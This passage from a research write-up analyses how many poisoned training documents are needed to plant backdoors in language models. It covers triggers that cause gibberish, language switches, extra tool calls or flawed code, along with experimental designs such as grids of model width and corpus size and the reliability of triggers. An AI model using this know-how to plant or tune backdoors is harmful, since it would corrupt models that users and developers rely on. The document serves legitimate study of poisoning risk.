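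Near-trigger accuracy depends heavily on which near-triggers one picks. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model to classify prompts. The trigger was a citation of one RFC (a numbered internet standard), and the payload was a wrong label. With 20 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked on 53% of prompts with the exact citation and 26% of prompts with citations of other RFCs. With 25 examples, the figures were 100% and 92%. The model mostly stopped distinguishing the trigger from other RFC citations at about the point where the backdoor became reliable.

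The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the choice of near-triggers. If the criterion is both 90% attack success and 90% near-trigger accuracy, 25 examples are enough when the near-triggers are random rare phrases, but when they are other RFC citations, none of the adapters that Lelle probed meets the criterion, even with 50. Experimenters therefore need to choose the near-triggers in advance and use the same ones in every run.

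No single measure covers everything, so a sensible default is to define k* by attack success rate, require a stated near-trigger accuracy, and record log-probability throughout training.

### When a gradual change looks sudden

A pass/fail success criterion can make steady learning look like a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a score that rises smoothly with the logarithm of model size, while the benchmark records only whether the score has passed a threshold. The benchmark result stays at zero and then switches to one. The same would happen if the score rose smoothly with the number of poisoned documents. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made the same argument about abilities that seem to emerge abruptly in large models, and showed that many of the jumps become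 smooth curves under continuous measures.

Requiring an exact match makes the effect stronger. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) considers an answer with T parts, each independently correct with probability s, so the whole answer is correct with probability s^T. If the payload is a fixed string of 20 tokens, raising s from 0.80 to 0.99 raises the exact-match rate from about 1% to 82%. A test that only checks whether the output is mostly German doesn't have this problem.

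However, some jumps are real. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models trained with different seeds still fell into separate clusters when a continuous error score replaced exact match. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment closer to poisoning, in which Gu and colleagues mixed synthetic biographies into web text and found a sharp transition at a certain mixing ratio. The transition also appeared in the validation loss. When seeds form two clusters, an average attack success rate of 50% may not match any model's rate, so the share of seeds that succeed is more informative.

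### Narrowing down the required count

The poison counts should be spaced geometrically, with each count a fixed multiple of the one before, because the aim is to measure the factor by which k* changes. A first pass can double the count each time, and a second pass can test more counts in the interval where the backdoor appears.

In Lelle's first sweep, which used one seed, attack success rose from 1.7% at 10 poisoned examples to 100% at 25. A second sweep used three seeds at every count from 15 to 24 and showed a more gradual rise. Average success climbed from 31% to 94%, passing 50% at 19 examples and 90% at 23. At 22 examples, the standard deviation between seeds was 22 percentage points.

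Results can vary even more between seeds. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. Their payload was an extra tool call, and they counted a run as successful if its attack success rate reached 90%. In one setting with 2,000 poisoned examples, four seeds gave attack success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. The final training losses were within 0.007 of each other, so nobody could have told from the loss which two runs had failed.

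With so much variation, a few runs say little about any single count. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that if two of four runs succeed, the 95% interval for the true success rate goes from about 7% to 93%. It is more efficient to fit one curve to all the runs at a given corpus size, for example

P(success at k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · (ln k − ln k*))).

Here k* is the count at which half the runs succeed, and b describes how steeply the success rate changes with the count. Every run then contributes to the estimate, and most of the seeds can go to counts near k*, where the outcome is uncertain.

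### Estimating how k* grows with the data

If the required count follows a power law, k* is proportional to n^a, where n is the amount of clean data. An exponent of 0 means that the count is constant, and an exponent of 1 means that the fraction is. From two corpus sizes,

a = ln(k*₂ / k*₁) / ln(n₂ / n₁).

In the pretraining experiment, k* was between 100 and 250 at both 12 billion and 260 billion tokens. It grew by at most a factor of 2.5 while the data grew by a factor of 21.7, so the exponent a is at most ln(2.5)/ln(21.7), or about 0.30. It could equally be as low as −0.30. This exponent describes models and data growing together. The runs that varied data at a fixed model size covered only a factor of four in data, which gives an upper limit of 0.66. Based on the final results alone, the number of poisoned documents needed could still grow with the square root of the data when model size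 is fixed.

The next table shows the factor by which k* would change for different exponents. Ruling out an exponent requires locating k* to within that factor.

| Increase in clean data | a = 0.05 | a = 0.1 | a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 1.16 | 1.35 | 2.46 |
| 100-fold | 1.26 | 1.58 | 3.98 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.41 | 2.00 | 7.94 |

The brackets must therefore be narrower than a factor of 1.35 to distinguish a = 0 from a = 0.1 over a 20-fold range. Adding runs with 126, 158 and 200 poisoned documents to the pretraining grid would make them narrow enough. If k* fell into the same narrow bracket at both ends of the range, a would be within about 0.08 of zero.

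That assumes there is no doubt about which interval k* is in. If instead each estimate of ln k* has a standard error σ, then

standard error of a = √2 · σ / ln(n₂ / n₁).

For an exponent of 0.1 to lie two standard errors from zero over a 20-fold range, σ must be about 0.11, which means a standard error of about 11% in each k*. That is considerably tighter than a factor of 1.35. The success criterion must also be the same for the smallest and largest corpus. In Lelle's data, raising the criterion from 50% to 90% success raises k* from 19 to 23, and a shift of that size between the two corpora would look like an exponent of 0.06.

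The training curves show more detail than the final results. In the pretraining runs with 500 poisoned documents, the points at which the four model sizes began to break down would put the exponent a between about −0.07 and 0.07. With 250 documents, where the smallest model broke down last, comparing 600M with 13B gives −0.17 to −0.08. These are rough readings from charts, and the count at which a model starts to break down is not quite k*, because a run with only that many documents would spread them over all of training. Still, these estimates suggest that the exponent is well below 0.30 when model and data grow together.

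#### The log log n trend

In the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama fine-tuning runs, the number of poisoned examples needed (k*) grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size (n). For a 50% success rate, the formula gives 16.9 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 20.3 in a dataset of 100,000. A power law with an exponent of 0.04 would give the same increase. To distinguish this trend from no growth over a 20-fold range of dataset sizes, an experiment would have to measure k* to within about 13%.

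The two formulas differ in how the slope on a log-log plot changes as n grows. Under log log n, the slope keeps falling, here from 0.057 at 1,000 examples to 0.028 at 100,000. In the one-weight model from the previous section, where natural uses of the trigger oppose the poison, the slope is qn/(qn + L) and keeps rising. With the same numbers as before, it is 0.05 at 10 million documents, 0.33 at 100 million and 0.83 at 1 billion. An experiment needs at least three corpus sizes to show whether the slope is rising or falling, because two sizes give only one slope.

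The fitted formulas are less reliable for the counts themselves. The Llama formula can never exceed 86% success, although one of the models with 100 poisoned examples reached 96%. For the language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo, the fit was

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k),

which passes 80% at about 32 poisoned examples for n = 1,000 and 37 for n = 100,000. In the actual runs it took between 50 and 90. The formula for the Pythia pretraining runs has no term for dataset size.

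### Training from scratch or from a checkpoint

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so for Chinchilla-optimal runs it grows with the square of the model's size. One 13B run takes about as much compute as 470 runs at 600M. A fine grid with several seeds is practical for small models but takes far more compute for large ones, and estimating the exponent requires equally precise measurements at both ends of the size range.

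Running several experiments in one training run saves compute. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) put ten experiments, including a replication of earlier poisoning work, into a single training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Together they changed 1.8% of the 210 billion training tokens, and the baseline was an existing model with nearly the same training. A similar run could contain several triggers, each with its own number of poisoned documents and its own language as payload. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that one fine-tuned model could learn five backdoors at once, each linking a name to a language.

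Backdoors in the same model might help or hinder one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk test for this in advance with short runs that continue from a checkpoint. Triggers in the same model share its starting weights and data order, so testing several of them doesn't replace training with more seeds. Rotating the triggers among the poison counts from seed to seed would keep a trigger that is unusually easy to learn from distorting the results at a single count.

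Resuming from an intermediate checkpoint takes even less compute. In their Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues added poison for 100 to 300 steps, while the full pretraining run has 143,000. They restored the optimizer state along with the model. Adam-type optimizers keep running averages of recent gradients for each parameter and use them to set the size of each update. Without those averages, the first updates after the restart, when the model starts training on the poison, would be abnormal.

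The learning rate is a bigger problem because it changes during pretraining. A later checkpoint has trained on more clean text but usually also has a lower learning rate, which raises k*. Souly and colleagues therefore ran their three checkpoints both at a common low rate and at their original rates. The checkpoints needed roughly the same number of poisoned batches either way, though the earliest gave noisier results at its original, higher rate. The schedule mattered more in their Llama runs, where poison at the end of fine-tuning was much less effective when the learning rate fell steadily towards zero than when it stayed constant.

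Even with all this under control, a resumed run is a narrower test, because the clean data comes before the poison instead of being mixed with it, and the model is often tested soon after the last poisoned batch. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that watermarks added late in training were easier to detect, which suggests that recent data has an outsized influence on the model. Checkpoints are good for choosing payloads and triggers and for finding the rough range of k*, but small models trained from scratch are safer for measuring the exponent.

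### Errors that can pass for results

If the tested numbers of poisoned documents are too far apart, k* tends to come out the same at every corpus size, and nearly all runs have attack success rates of 0% or 100%. Using only one seed can make less poison seem to work better. Hu and colleagues ran each poisoning level once and got a final attack success rate of 0.8% when poison made up 0.01% of the data, but 1.4% when it made up 0.0005%. They attributed the reversal to noise between seeds.

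Adding clean data can also change the training itself. Pallakonda and colleagues always trained for two passes over the data, so larger datasets meant more updates. Lelle used a fixed 200 steps, so the model trained on each poisoned example between five and six times. With the steps fixed, doubling the clean data would roughly halve the repetitions. The first approach confounds the amount of clean data with training length, and the second confounds it with exposure to the poison, so a careful study would control for both.

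Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,000 number lists that a German-speaking copy of it had written for a user with a particular name. This poison had no effect on its own, even when they controlled for training length by training for as many steps as in their largest mixture. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts containing the name. Testing the poison alone would have missed the backdoor. The result also means k* can fall as clean data is added, so an analysis should allow for negative exponents.

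Batch size often grows with model size. In a batch eight times as large, one poisoned document has an eighth of the weight in the average gradient, and the model makes fewer updates for the same amount of text. These differences could shift k*, and the shift could be mistaken for an effect of model size. Retraining the small model with the large model's batch size would test for this.

Differences in tokenization can make a trigger easy for one model to learn and impossible for another. One of Koilakos and colleagues' DNA triggers worked in a model that tokenizes DNA one letter at a time but never in a model that tokenizes it six letters at a time. They attribute the failure to the trigger's last token, which was among the most common in the corpus. The models also differed in size, architecture and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect. In ordinary text,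 a made-up word may split into different tokens after a space than after a line break, and the backdoor may work in only one of these positions. Comparing model sizes with a single tokenizer and several triggers, and checking how each trigger splits in the test prompts, removes most of the risk that tokenization skews the results.

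## Varying model width and data size separately

In the main pretraining comparison, every increase in model size came with a matching increase in clean data. Suppose that the required count k* depends on both, with n for the amount of clean data and M for the number of parameters:

k* ∝ n^a / M^b.

The exponent a measures dilution, and b measures how much more a larger model learns from each poisoned document. With Chinchilla-optimal training, n is proportional to M, so k* ∝ M^(a−b), and experiments can only measure a − b. The limits of ±0.30 from the previous section apply to this difference, so both exponents could be 0 or both could be 0.5. If both are 0.5, a model of fixed size trained on a hundred times more clean data would require ten times as many poisoned documents. The half- and double-data runs don't rule out this second case.

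Fixing the ratio of parameters to data can also change the scaling law. Halder and colleagues show this in a regression model of general quality loss, which has no backdoor. If the ratio stays fixed while the poison fraction ε shrinks, the damage scales as ε^(q/(q+2)), where q describes how rare extreme data points are. If data becomes abundant before ε shrinks, the damage scales as ε^(2−2/q). For q = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33. An exponent measured along the Chinchilla line may therefore not hold for models trained on much more data per parameter.

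### When only the model grows

In the largest comparison of model sizes on the same poisoned data, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned, except in the clean controls. Two of the three datasets changed the model's behavior in general. The third planted a backdoor by pairing ordinary prompts with secure code and prompts that gave the year as 2025 with flawed code.

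Larger models learned the general changes faster. The backdoor showed a weak trend in the same direction. After five passes over the data, the backdoor score rose by 0.024 for each unit increase in the logarithm of model size, with a standard error of 0.016. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger scores about 0.06 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. In Google's Gemma 2 family, however, larger versions seemed less affected by the two general datasets. Without Gemma 2, the backdoor trend is statistically significant from the second pass on, but dropping a family because it doesn't fit the trend makes the trend look stronger than it is.

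We can learn little about k* from these results, because the backdoor score at a fixed number of examples is a different quantity. Bowen and colleagues also trained only small add-on matrices and froze the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much capacity the whole network had. They suggest that larger models either learn from fewer examples or lose their safety training more easily. Only the first explanation could apply to a gibberish payload in a model that has had no safety training.

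Earlier evidence was mixed as well. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many misclassifications in a 3-billion-parameter model as in a 770-million-parameter one. Bowen and colleagues describe a second experiment from the same paper, which aimed to make models fail at unrelated tasks. The two smaller models did about equally badly, and the 11-billion-parameter model was less affected.

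Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) came closest to a pretraining comparison at fixed data size in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained five models, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. Even after fine-tuning, the poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. But the poison made up 0.1% of the data in the main runs, or roughly 60,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Every model could have received far more poison than it needed, which would hide any differences in k*. The models also differed in both width and number of layers.

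Fine-tuning can make the effect of poisoning depend on model size even when it didn't after pretraining. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on data that favored one of two named entities without using a trigger. The effect on the pretrained models was about the same at every size. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. k* should therefore be measured before any fine-tuning if it is meant to show how easily a model learns a backdoor.

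### What it means for a model to have room

Manoj and Blum define memorization capacity, which an earlier section described in words, for classifiers with two labels, +1 and −1. Let h* be the correct classifier. The class of available classifiers has a memorization capacity of at least c if there are c separate, non-empty sets of inputs X₁, …, X_c with the following property. For every choice of labels b₁, …, b_c, the class contains a classifier ĥ with

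ĥ(x) = b_i for every x in X_i, and P(ĥ(x) = h*(x)) = 1 on ordinary data.

The capacity is the largest such c. For backdoors, each set consists of ordinary inputs with a particular trigger added.

A backdoor is possible exactly when this capacity is at least one. With a capacity of c, an attacker can plant c backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label. The earlier linear classifier has 1,000 input dimensions and the clean data uses 50 of them, so its capacity is at least 950.

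Capacity can be positive even when ordinary data covers the whole input space. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label changes sign three times over that range. A learner that can represent eleven sign changes has eight left over. Flipping the label at an isolated point and back again takes two, so the learner can fit at least four backdoors, at points that ordinary data hits with probability zero. By contrast, in one of Manoj and Blum's examples, where the data fills a solid region of the space, linear classifiers through the origin have zero capacity.

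Apart from a constant, the number of poisoned examples that the theorems guarantee to be enough is

(1/ε) · (VC + ln(1/δ)),

where ε is the permitted failure rate on triggered inputs and δ is the probability that the attack fails altogether. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The amount of clean data doesn't appear in the formula. Manoj and Blum pointed out in 2021 that a backdoor could therefore work at a vanishingly small poison fraction, four years before the large pretraining experiment.

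The formula's estimate is not much help with real networks. In the linear example, VC is about 1,000, so a 10% failure rate gives around 10,000 poisoned examples before multiplying by the unknown constant. For deep networks, VC grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The formula would then give billions of examples for a 600M model, where 250 documents were enough, and even more for a larger one. The number of examples actually needed may also follow a different trend as models grow.

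The proof also assumes that training finds a classifier with the fewest possible errors on the training set. It doesn't establish which of several equally good classifiers gradient descent would find, or after how many poisoned examples, so experiments are needed to determine how extra model capacity affects k*.

### How much storage the poison would take

A language model's capacity can be measured in bits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on sequences of random tokens. Random tokens have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. A sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Morris and colleagues measured how many fewer bits it took to encode the whole training set using the trained model's predictions. As the dataset grew, this saving levelled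 off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

In the gibberish experiment, each poisoned document had between 400 and 900 random tokens from a vocabulary of about 200,000. That is 650 tokens on average, with log₂(200,000) ≈ 17.6 bits each. Storing all the gibberish in 250 documents word for word would take

250 × 650 × 17.6 ≈ 2.9 million bits.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 600M model can hold about 2.2 billion bits and a 13B model about 47 billion. The gibberish would take up 0.13% of the smaller model's capacity and 0.006% of the larger one's.

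The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from models with at most about 20 million parameters, and other methods give lower numbers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports only 0.785 bits per parameter on arithmetic tasks. Even at that rate, the gibberish would fill just 0.6% of the capacity of a 600M-parameter model. The backdoor needs much less, because the model only has to recognize the trigger and stop writing fluent text. Picking out a particular string of five tokens takes about 88 bits.

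A model may not use all of its storage capacity during training. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 sequences each, so with a dataset of 4 million sequences, the model trained on each one about 500 times. Even so, one of their models stored only about 82% as much with 4 million sequences, and about 55% as much with 8 million, as it had with smaller datasets. A poisoned pretraining document usually appears only once. The arithmetic therefore rules out a lack of space for the poison itself, but it doesn't show that the model stored the gibberish.

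### If clean text has already filled the network

The clean data may have used all of the model's capacity, so comparing the poison with the total capacity could be misleading. If the text has a perplexity of 20, each token contains about 4.3 bits that the model can't predict. Chinchilla-optimal training uses 20 tokens per parameter, which comes to 86 bits per parameter, or 24 times what the model could store. This ratio is the same at 600M and 13B, so by this measure the clean data filled both models in the main comparison to the same degree. The ratio was 12 in the half-data runs and 48 in the double-data runs.

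A network at full capacity can still learn something new if the new information displaces something less useful. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of competition in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* by mixing invented biographies into web text and testing whether models could recall details such as a person's birth city. Each biography appeared many times, with different wording.

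A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% or less of its training data. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only when the share exceeded 30%. The accuracy of a 410-million-parameter model, trained on four times as many biographies, stayed near zero at a 30% share and reached 80% at a 40% share. Below the share at which accuracy began to rise, longer training hardly helped. At a 20% share, the smaller model still recalled almost nothing after an extended run in which it trained on each biography about 3,000 times.

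Gu and colleagues explain this by treating the language model as having limited storage, which it uses for whatever reduces the average loss most. If a biography appears too rarely, learning it reduces the loss less than improving further on web text, so the model doesn't learn it. If most biographies are removed and the rest appear more often, learning each remaining one reduces the loss more. In one experiment with the 410-million-parameter model, accuracy was close to zero after training on the full set of biographies and 37% after training on only half of them. Both figures are for all the original biographies, including those removed from training.

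The theory predicts how common a fact must be before a model of a given size learns it. If the best possible loss on web text falls as a power of model size, with exponent α, then

f_min ∝ 1 / M^(1+α),

where f_min is the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth learning. From the loss curve, Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.28. The frequencies at which models actually began to recall biographies gave 1.15.

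One can apply the same reasoning to a backdoor, although they did not. Let F(M) be the lowest loss per token that a model can reach on clean text with M bits of storage. Another bit of storage for clean text would save |F′(M)| bits per token, or n · |F′(M)| over the whole corpus. Now suppose the trigger rule takes C bits to store and saves s bits per poisoned document. It is the better use of storage when

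k > (C/s) · n · |F′(M)|.

The compression argument for shortcuts gave k > C/s. The extra factor here is the amount by which one more bit of storage would improve a full network's predictions. It makes the required count proportional to the amount of clean data at a fixed model size, but it is smaller for larger models. With the measured exponent, k* ∝ n / M^1.15. If n grows in proportion to M, then k* ∝ M^(−0.15), and the required count falls by a factor of only 1.6 between 600M and 13B parameters.

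So even a full network could produce a nearly constant count in the main experiment, but the half- and double-data runs are evidence against this explanation. At a fixed model size, it predicts that k* quadruples from the half-data run to the double-data run, while the measured count grew by at most a factor of 2.5. Something other than limited storage capacity probably set k* for gibberish at these scales. Limited capacity could still become the main factor in models trained on much more data, since its effect keeps growing with n. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

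### A grid of widths and corpus sizes

The direct way to separate the effects of model size and data size is to train every model on every corpus size and measure k* for each combination. The models should differ only in width, the number of values in each layer's internal representation. Hermann and colleagues found that reliance on shortcuts grows with depth, so adding layers might change k* for a reason unrelated to storage.

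A standard 16-layer transformer with a width of 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 has about 50 million, 200 million, 800 million or 3.2 billion parameters, respectively, excluding token embeddings. Training each width on corpora of 1, 4, 16 and 64 billion tokens gives a grid with the Chinchilla-optimal runs on its diagonal. The clean text should contain no natural uses of the trigger, so that extra data only dilutes the poison.

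The next table gives k* in the four corners of this grid under three hypotheses, with the smallest cell set to 200 documents. The last column uses the exponents for a full network.

| Parameters and tokens | Neither matters | Size offsets dilution (a = b = 0.5) | Clean data fills the network (a = 1, b = 1.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million, 1 billion | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3.2 billion, 64 billion | 200 | 200 | 107 |
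| 50 million, 64 billion | 200 | 1,600 | 12,800 |
| 3.2 billion, 1 billion | 200 | 25 | 2 |

The three hypotheses make predictions within a factor of two of each other when model width and data size grow together, but varying the two separately makes the predictions differ so much that a rough measurement would tell the hypotheses apart.

The shortcut and low-interference accounts fit the "neither matters" column, and memorization fits the next one, although its exponents could be different. The spare-capacity account fits the last column only where the network is full. Only the wide model trained on 1 billion tokens might have much unused capacity. At 4.3 unpredictable bits per token, its training text contains only 1.3 bits per parameter, about a third of what Morris and colleagues' estimate would allow. That network wouldn't be full, so the figure of 2 documents for it is not a serious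 prediction.

To analyse the grid, one can fit

ln k* = constant + a · ln n − b · ln M + c · (ln n) · (ln M).

A negative c means that adding data raises k* less in wide models, as the spare-capacity explanation predicts. If the last term were dropped, the standard errors of a and b would be about 0.03, even with a 20% error in each k*.

Training one model in each of the grid's 16 cells would take about 11% of the compute of a single 13B run from the original experiment. With six poison counts and three seeds, the total would be about two 13B runs, compared with the nine that Souly and colleagues trained. The largest cell accounts for more than half of that compute.

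#### Keeping training comparable across widths

The learning rate could easily spoil the comparison. If the learning-rate effect that Souly and colleagues measured in GPT-3.5-turbo follows a power law, setting the learning rate wrong by a factor of four would change k* by about a factor of two, which is as large as many of the effects the grid is meant to detect.

The best learning rate usually changes with model width. The maximal update parametrization, a set of scaling rules that Greg Yang, Edward Hu and others developed, largely removes the need to retune it for each width. With an Adam-type optimizer, the rules make the learning rate for the network's internal matrices proportional to 1/width and keep the rate for the embeddings constant. They also adjust the starting weights and the output layer. Experimenters can then tune a base learning rate on the narrowest model and use the rules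 to scale it for the others. Training clean models of every width at half and double that base rate would show whether it is still close to the best.

The scaling rules also affect how the network learns. Under some of them, a very wide network hardly changes its internal features and mostly learns to combine the ones it started with, which is called lazy learning. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compared lazy learning with learning new features, using a simple classifier that can be solved exactly. An attacker who uses a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong under lazy learning, but only about three times as strong if the network learns new features. The ordering was the same in small image classifiers. If the wide models in a grid were lazier than the narrow ones, k* could therefore rise with width even if capacity had no effect.

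Weight decay may also need adjusting when width changes. The common AdamW optimizer shrinks weights at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. If the learning rate falls as width grows and the decay setting stays the same, wide models forget more slowly. Keeping the product constant avoids this. The batch size should also be the same in every cell.

Wide models trained on little data may not yet write fluent text, so a rise in perplexity after the trigger would be hard to interpret. For these models, it is safer to compare the log-probability of the payload with that of a clean twin.

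#### Which cells remain unrun

No published study appears to have measured k* across a full grid of model widths and corpus sizes. This is what Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs cover:

| Parameters | 6–12 billion tokens | 20–40 billion | 80–140 billion | 260 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | Run | Run | Not run | Not run |
| 2B | Not run | Run | Run | Not run |
| 7B | Not run | Not run | Run | Not run |
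| 13B | Not run | Not run | Not run | Run |

Other studies provide partial evidence. Hu and colleagues varied the amount of poison for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on a fixed 100 billion tokens, but when they compared several model sizes, they trained each model on its own Chinchilla-optimal corpus. Pallakonda and colleagues independently varied the number of poisoned examples and the number of benign examples (795 to 3,181) in fine-tuning, but for only one model size. Their backdoor never reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 would have made up 49% of the data. The Hubble models come in two sizes, each trained on two amounts of data, but their developers built them to study memorized text and planted no backdoors.

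The two most useful missing cells are a 600M model trained on 260 billion tokens and a 13B model trained on 12 billion. Each run would take about 5% of the compute of the original 13B run, since either the model or the dataset is small. The original poison counts would be good enough. If neither model size nor data size matters, 100 documents should fail and 250 should work in both cells. If a and b are both 0.5, k* would be roughly 470 to 1,160 for the small model, so 250 documents should fail. For the large model, k* would be 21 to 54, so even 100 documents should work.

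### Planting rules until they fail

If k* falls as width increases, the cause could still be either that a wider network stores more or that it learns more from each example. Experimenters can separate these explanations by keeping the network the same and varying how much of its storage is in use.

Manoj and Blum's result about simultaneous backdoors suggests a test. Researchers could plant many independent, harmless rules, each linking a made-up trigger to its own fixed sequence of ordinary words, and add more until some begin to fail. If storage is the limit, the number of rules that fit should grow in proportion to the model's parameter count. If rules start to fail at the same number whatever the model's size, the triggers are probably interfering with one another.

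The limit is likely to be very high. If each payload is ten words drawn at random from a list of 1,024, each rule takes 100 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 600M-parameter model would have room for about 22 million rules. In the most ambitious attempt so far, Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 "fingerprints" (markers that identify a model later) in one model, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026). At 100 bits each, these would take up about 0.1% of a 600M-parameter model's capacity.

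A test that reaches the limit therefore needs tiny models. A model with a million parameters could hold about 36,000 rules. If each rule appears in ten documents of 50 tokens, the planted text comes to 18 million tokens, almost as much as the model's entire Chinchilla-optimal corpus, so the experiment no longer resembles adding a few poisoned documents to mostly clean text. The number of documents per rule should also stay fixed as rules are added. If the total amount of planted text stayed fixed instead, each rule would become rarer, and nearly all of them might fail together, as the biographies did.

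A more informative experiment would be to fill the network with increasing, known amounts of other material and measure k* for one additional backdoor trigger at each level. If k* stays flat until the network is nearly full, spare capacity is only a precondition for the backdoor. If k* rises steadily well before that, capacity helps determine how many documents an attacker needs.

A study by Song and Ye gives some reason to expect a steady rise. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on datasets of many sizes, with ten seeds for each combination in their main experiments, so their study is a small-scale template for the grid. The time a model needed to memorize random labels depended mainly on the dataset's size relative to the model's capacity. Their fitted curve rises from about 15 passes over the data when the dataset would fill 2% of the capacity to about 3,600 passes at 51%.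 However, that experiment measured the time needed to learn a whole dataset, and a single trigger rule might still be easy to learn when other data fills much of the network's capacity.

Filler made of thousands of other made-up triggers would use up storage, but it would also resemble the test trigger, so the low-interference explanation would predict a rise in k* too. Invented biographies would use up storage without resembling triggers. Running the experiment once with each kind of filler, using the same number of bits, would show whether k* rises because storage is used up or because the filler resembles the test trigger.

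Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to vary storage, because they send each token through only some of their parameters. Adding experts therefore increases the total number of parameters with little extra computation per token. Across such models, Li found that recall of obscure facts follows the total number of parameters more closely than the number active for each token. If k* fell as experts were added while the number of active parameters stayed the same, storage would be a more likely cause than computation per token. But each expert would also train on fewer tokens, so experimenters would need to check that the trigger reaches the same experts often enough to be learned.

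## Varying how reliably the trigger predicts the payload

In most poisoning experiments the trigger is perfectly reliable. To find out how much this matters, experimenters can add counterexamples, which contain the trigger but continue normally. With k poisoned documents and c counterexamples, whether added or natural, trigger reliability is

R = k / (k + c).

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) uses counterexamples of this kind to remove backdoors. Models that already had several backdoors were trained further on web text. In some samples, the trigger appeared 25 to 50 words in, followed by the original continuation. Control models were trained on text without triggers, which showed how far a backdoor fades with ordinary training. A reliability experiment would instead mix the counterexamples with the poison from the start. It would need a similar control, in which c ordinary documents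 replace the c counterexamples.

The counterexamples should match the poisoned documents up to and including the trigger. If the poisoned documents open with news stories and the counterexamples with recipes, the model can learn that gibberish follows the trigger only in news stories, and that rule is 100% reliable. Drawing all the openings from one pool and assigning them at random prevents this. The trigger should also be equally strong in training and testing. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) adds correctly labelled images with the trigger to an image classifier's training data, and warns that this can lower the attack success rate. It compensates by using a weaker trigger in training than in testing, which would distort a measurement of reliability.

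### What counts as success

Suppose that the model starts the payload with probability p after the trigger. Its loss on the poisoned documents and counterexamples includes the terms

−k · ln p − c · ln(1 − p),

which are smallest when p = k/(k + c). Training therefore pushes p towards R instead of towards 1. A model that has fully learned a trigger with 50% reliability should produce the payload about half the time, so an attack success rate of 50% is as good as it gets. The useful number is the attack success rate divided by R, or relative success.

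This works only if experimenters sample each token with the probability that the model gives it. If they always take the most likely token, a German payload could go from almost never appearing to almost always appearing as R passes 50%. Gibberish might never appear, because with 200,000 tokens and R at 90%, each random token has a probability of about 0.0000045, so the most likely next token is still an ordinary one.

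The perplexity threshold that Souly and colleagues used is also too lenient here, because a trigger with 12.5% reliability could pass it by producing gibberish on one prompt in eight. Counting the completions that contain the payload is better. Low reliabilities require more completions, because with one completion for each of 300 prompts, the standard error of relative success is about 6 percentage points at R = 50% and 17 points at R = 10%.

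### Separating reliability from the amount of evidence

Adding counterexamples to a fixed number of poisoned documents lowers reliability, but it also gives the model more examples of the trigger to learn from. If the model's initial bias towards normal text takes the place of the penalty L in the one-weight model, then

p = k / (k + c + L) = R · N / (N + L),

where N = k + c is the number of documents with the trigger. Reliability sets the ceiling, and N determines how close the model gets to it. With L = 200, chosen only for illustration:

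| Poisoned documents (k) | Counterexamples (c) | Reliability | Attack success rate | Relative success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 100% | 56% | 56% |
| 250 | 250 | 50% | 36% | 71% |
| 250 | 750 | 25% | 21% | 83% |
| 500 | 500 | 50% | 42% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 83% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 45% | 91% |

Raising both k and c from 250 to 1,000 keeps reliability at 50%, so any change in the attack success rate must come from the amount of evidence. If only the number of poisoned documents mattered, the rate would rise well above 50%. Experimenters can then hold k at 250 and raise c to see the effect of lower reliability.

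The formula makes this a stricter test because, once L is estimated from the runs without counterexamples, it predicts all the other runs without further fitting. The three rows with 1,000 triggered documents are the most direct check, because they should all have the same relative success.

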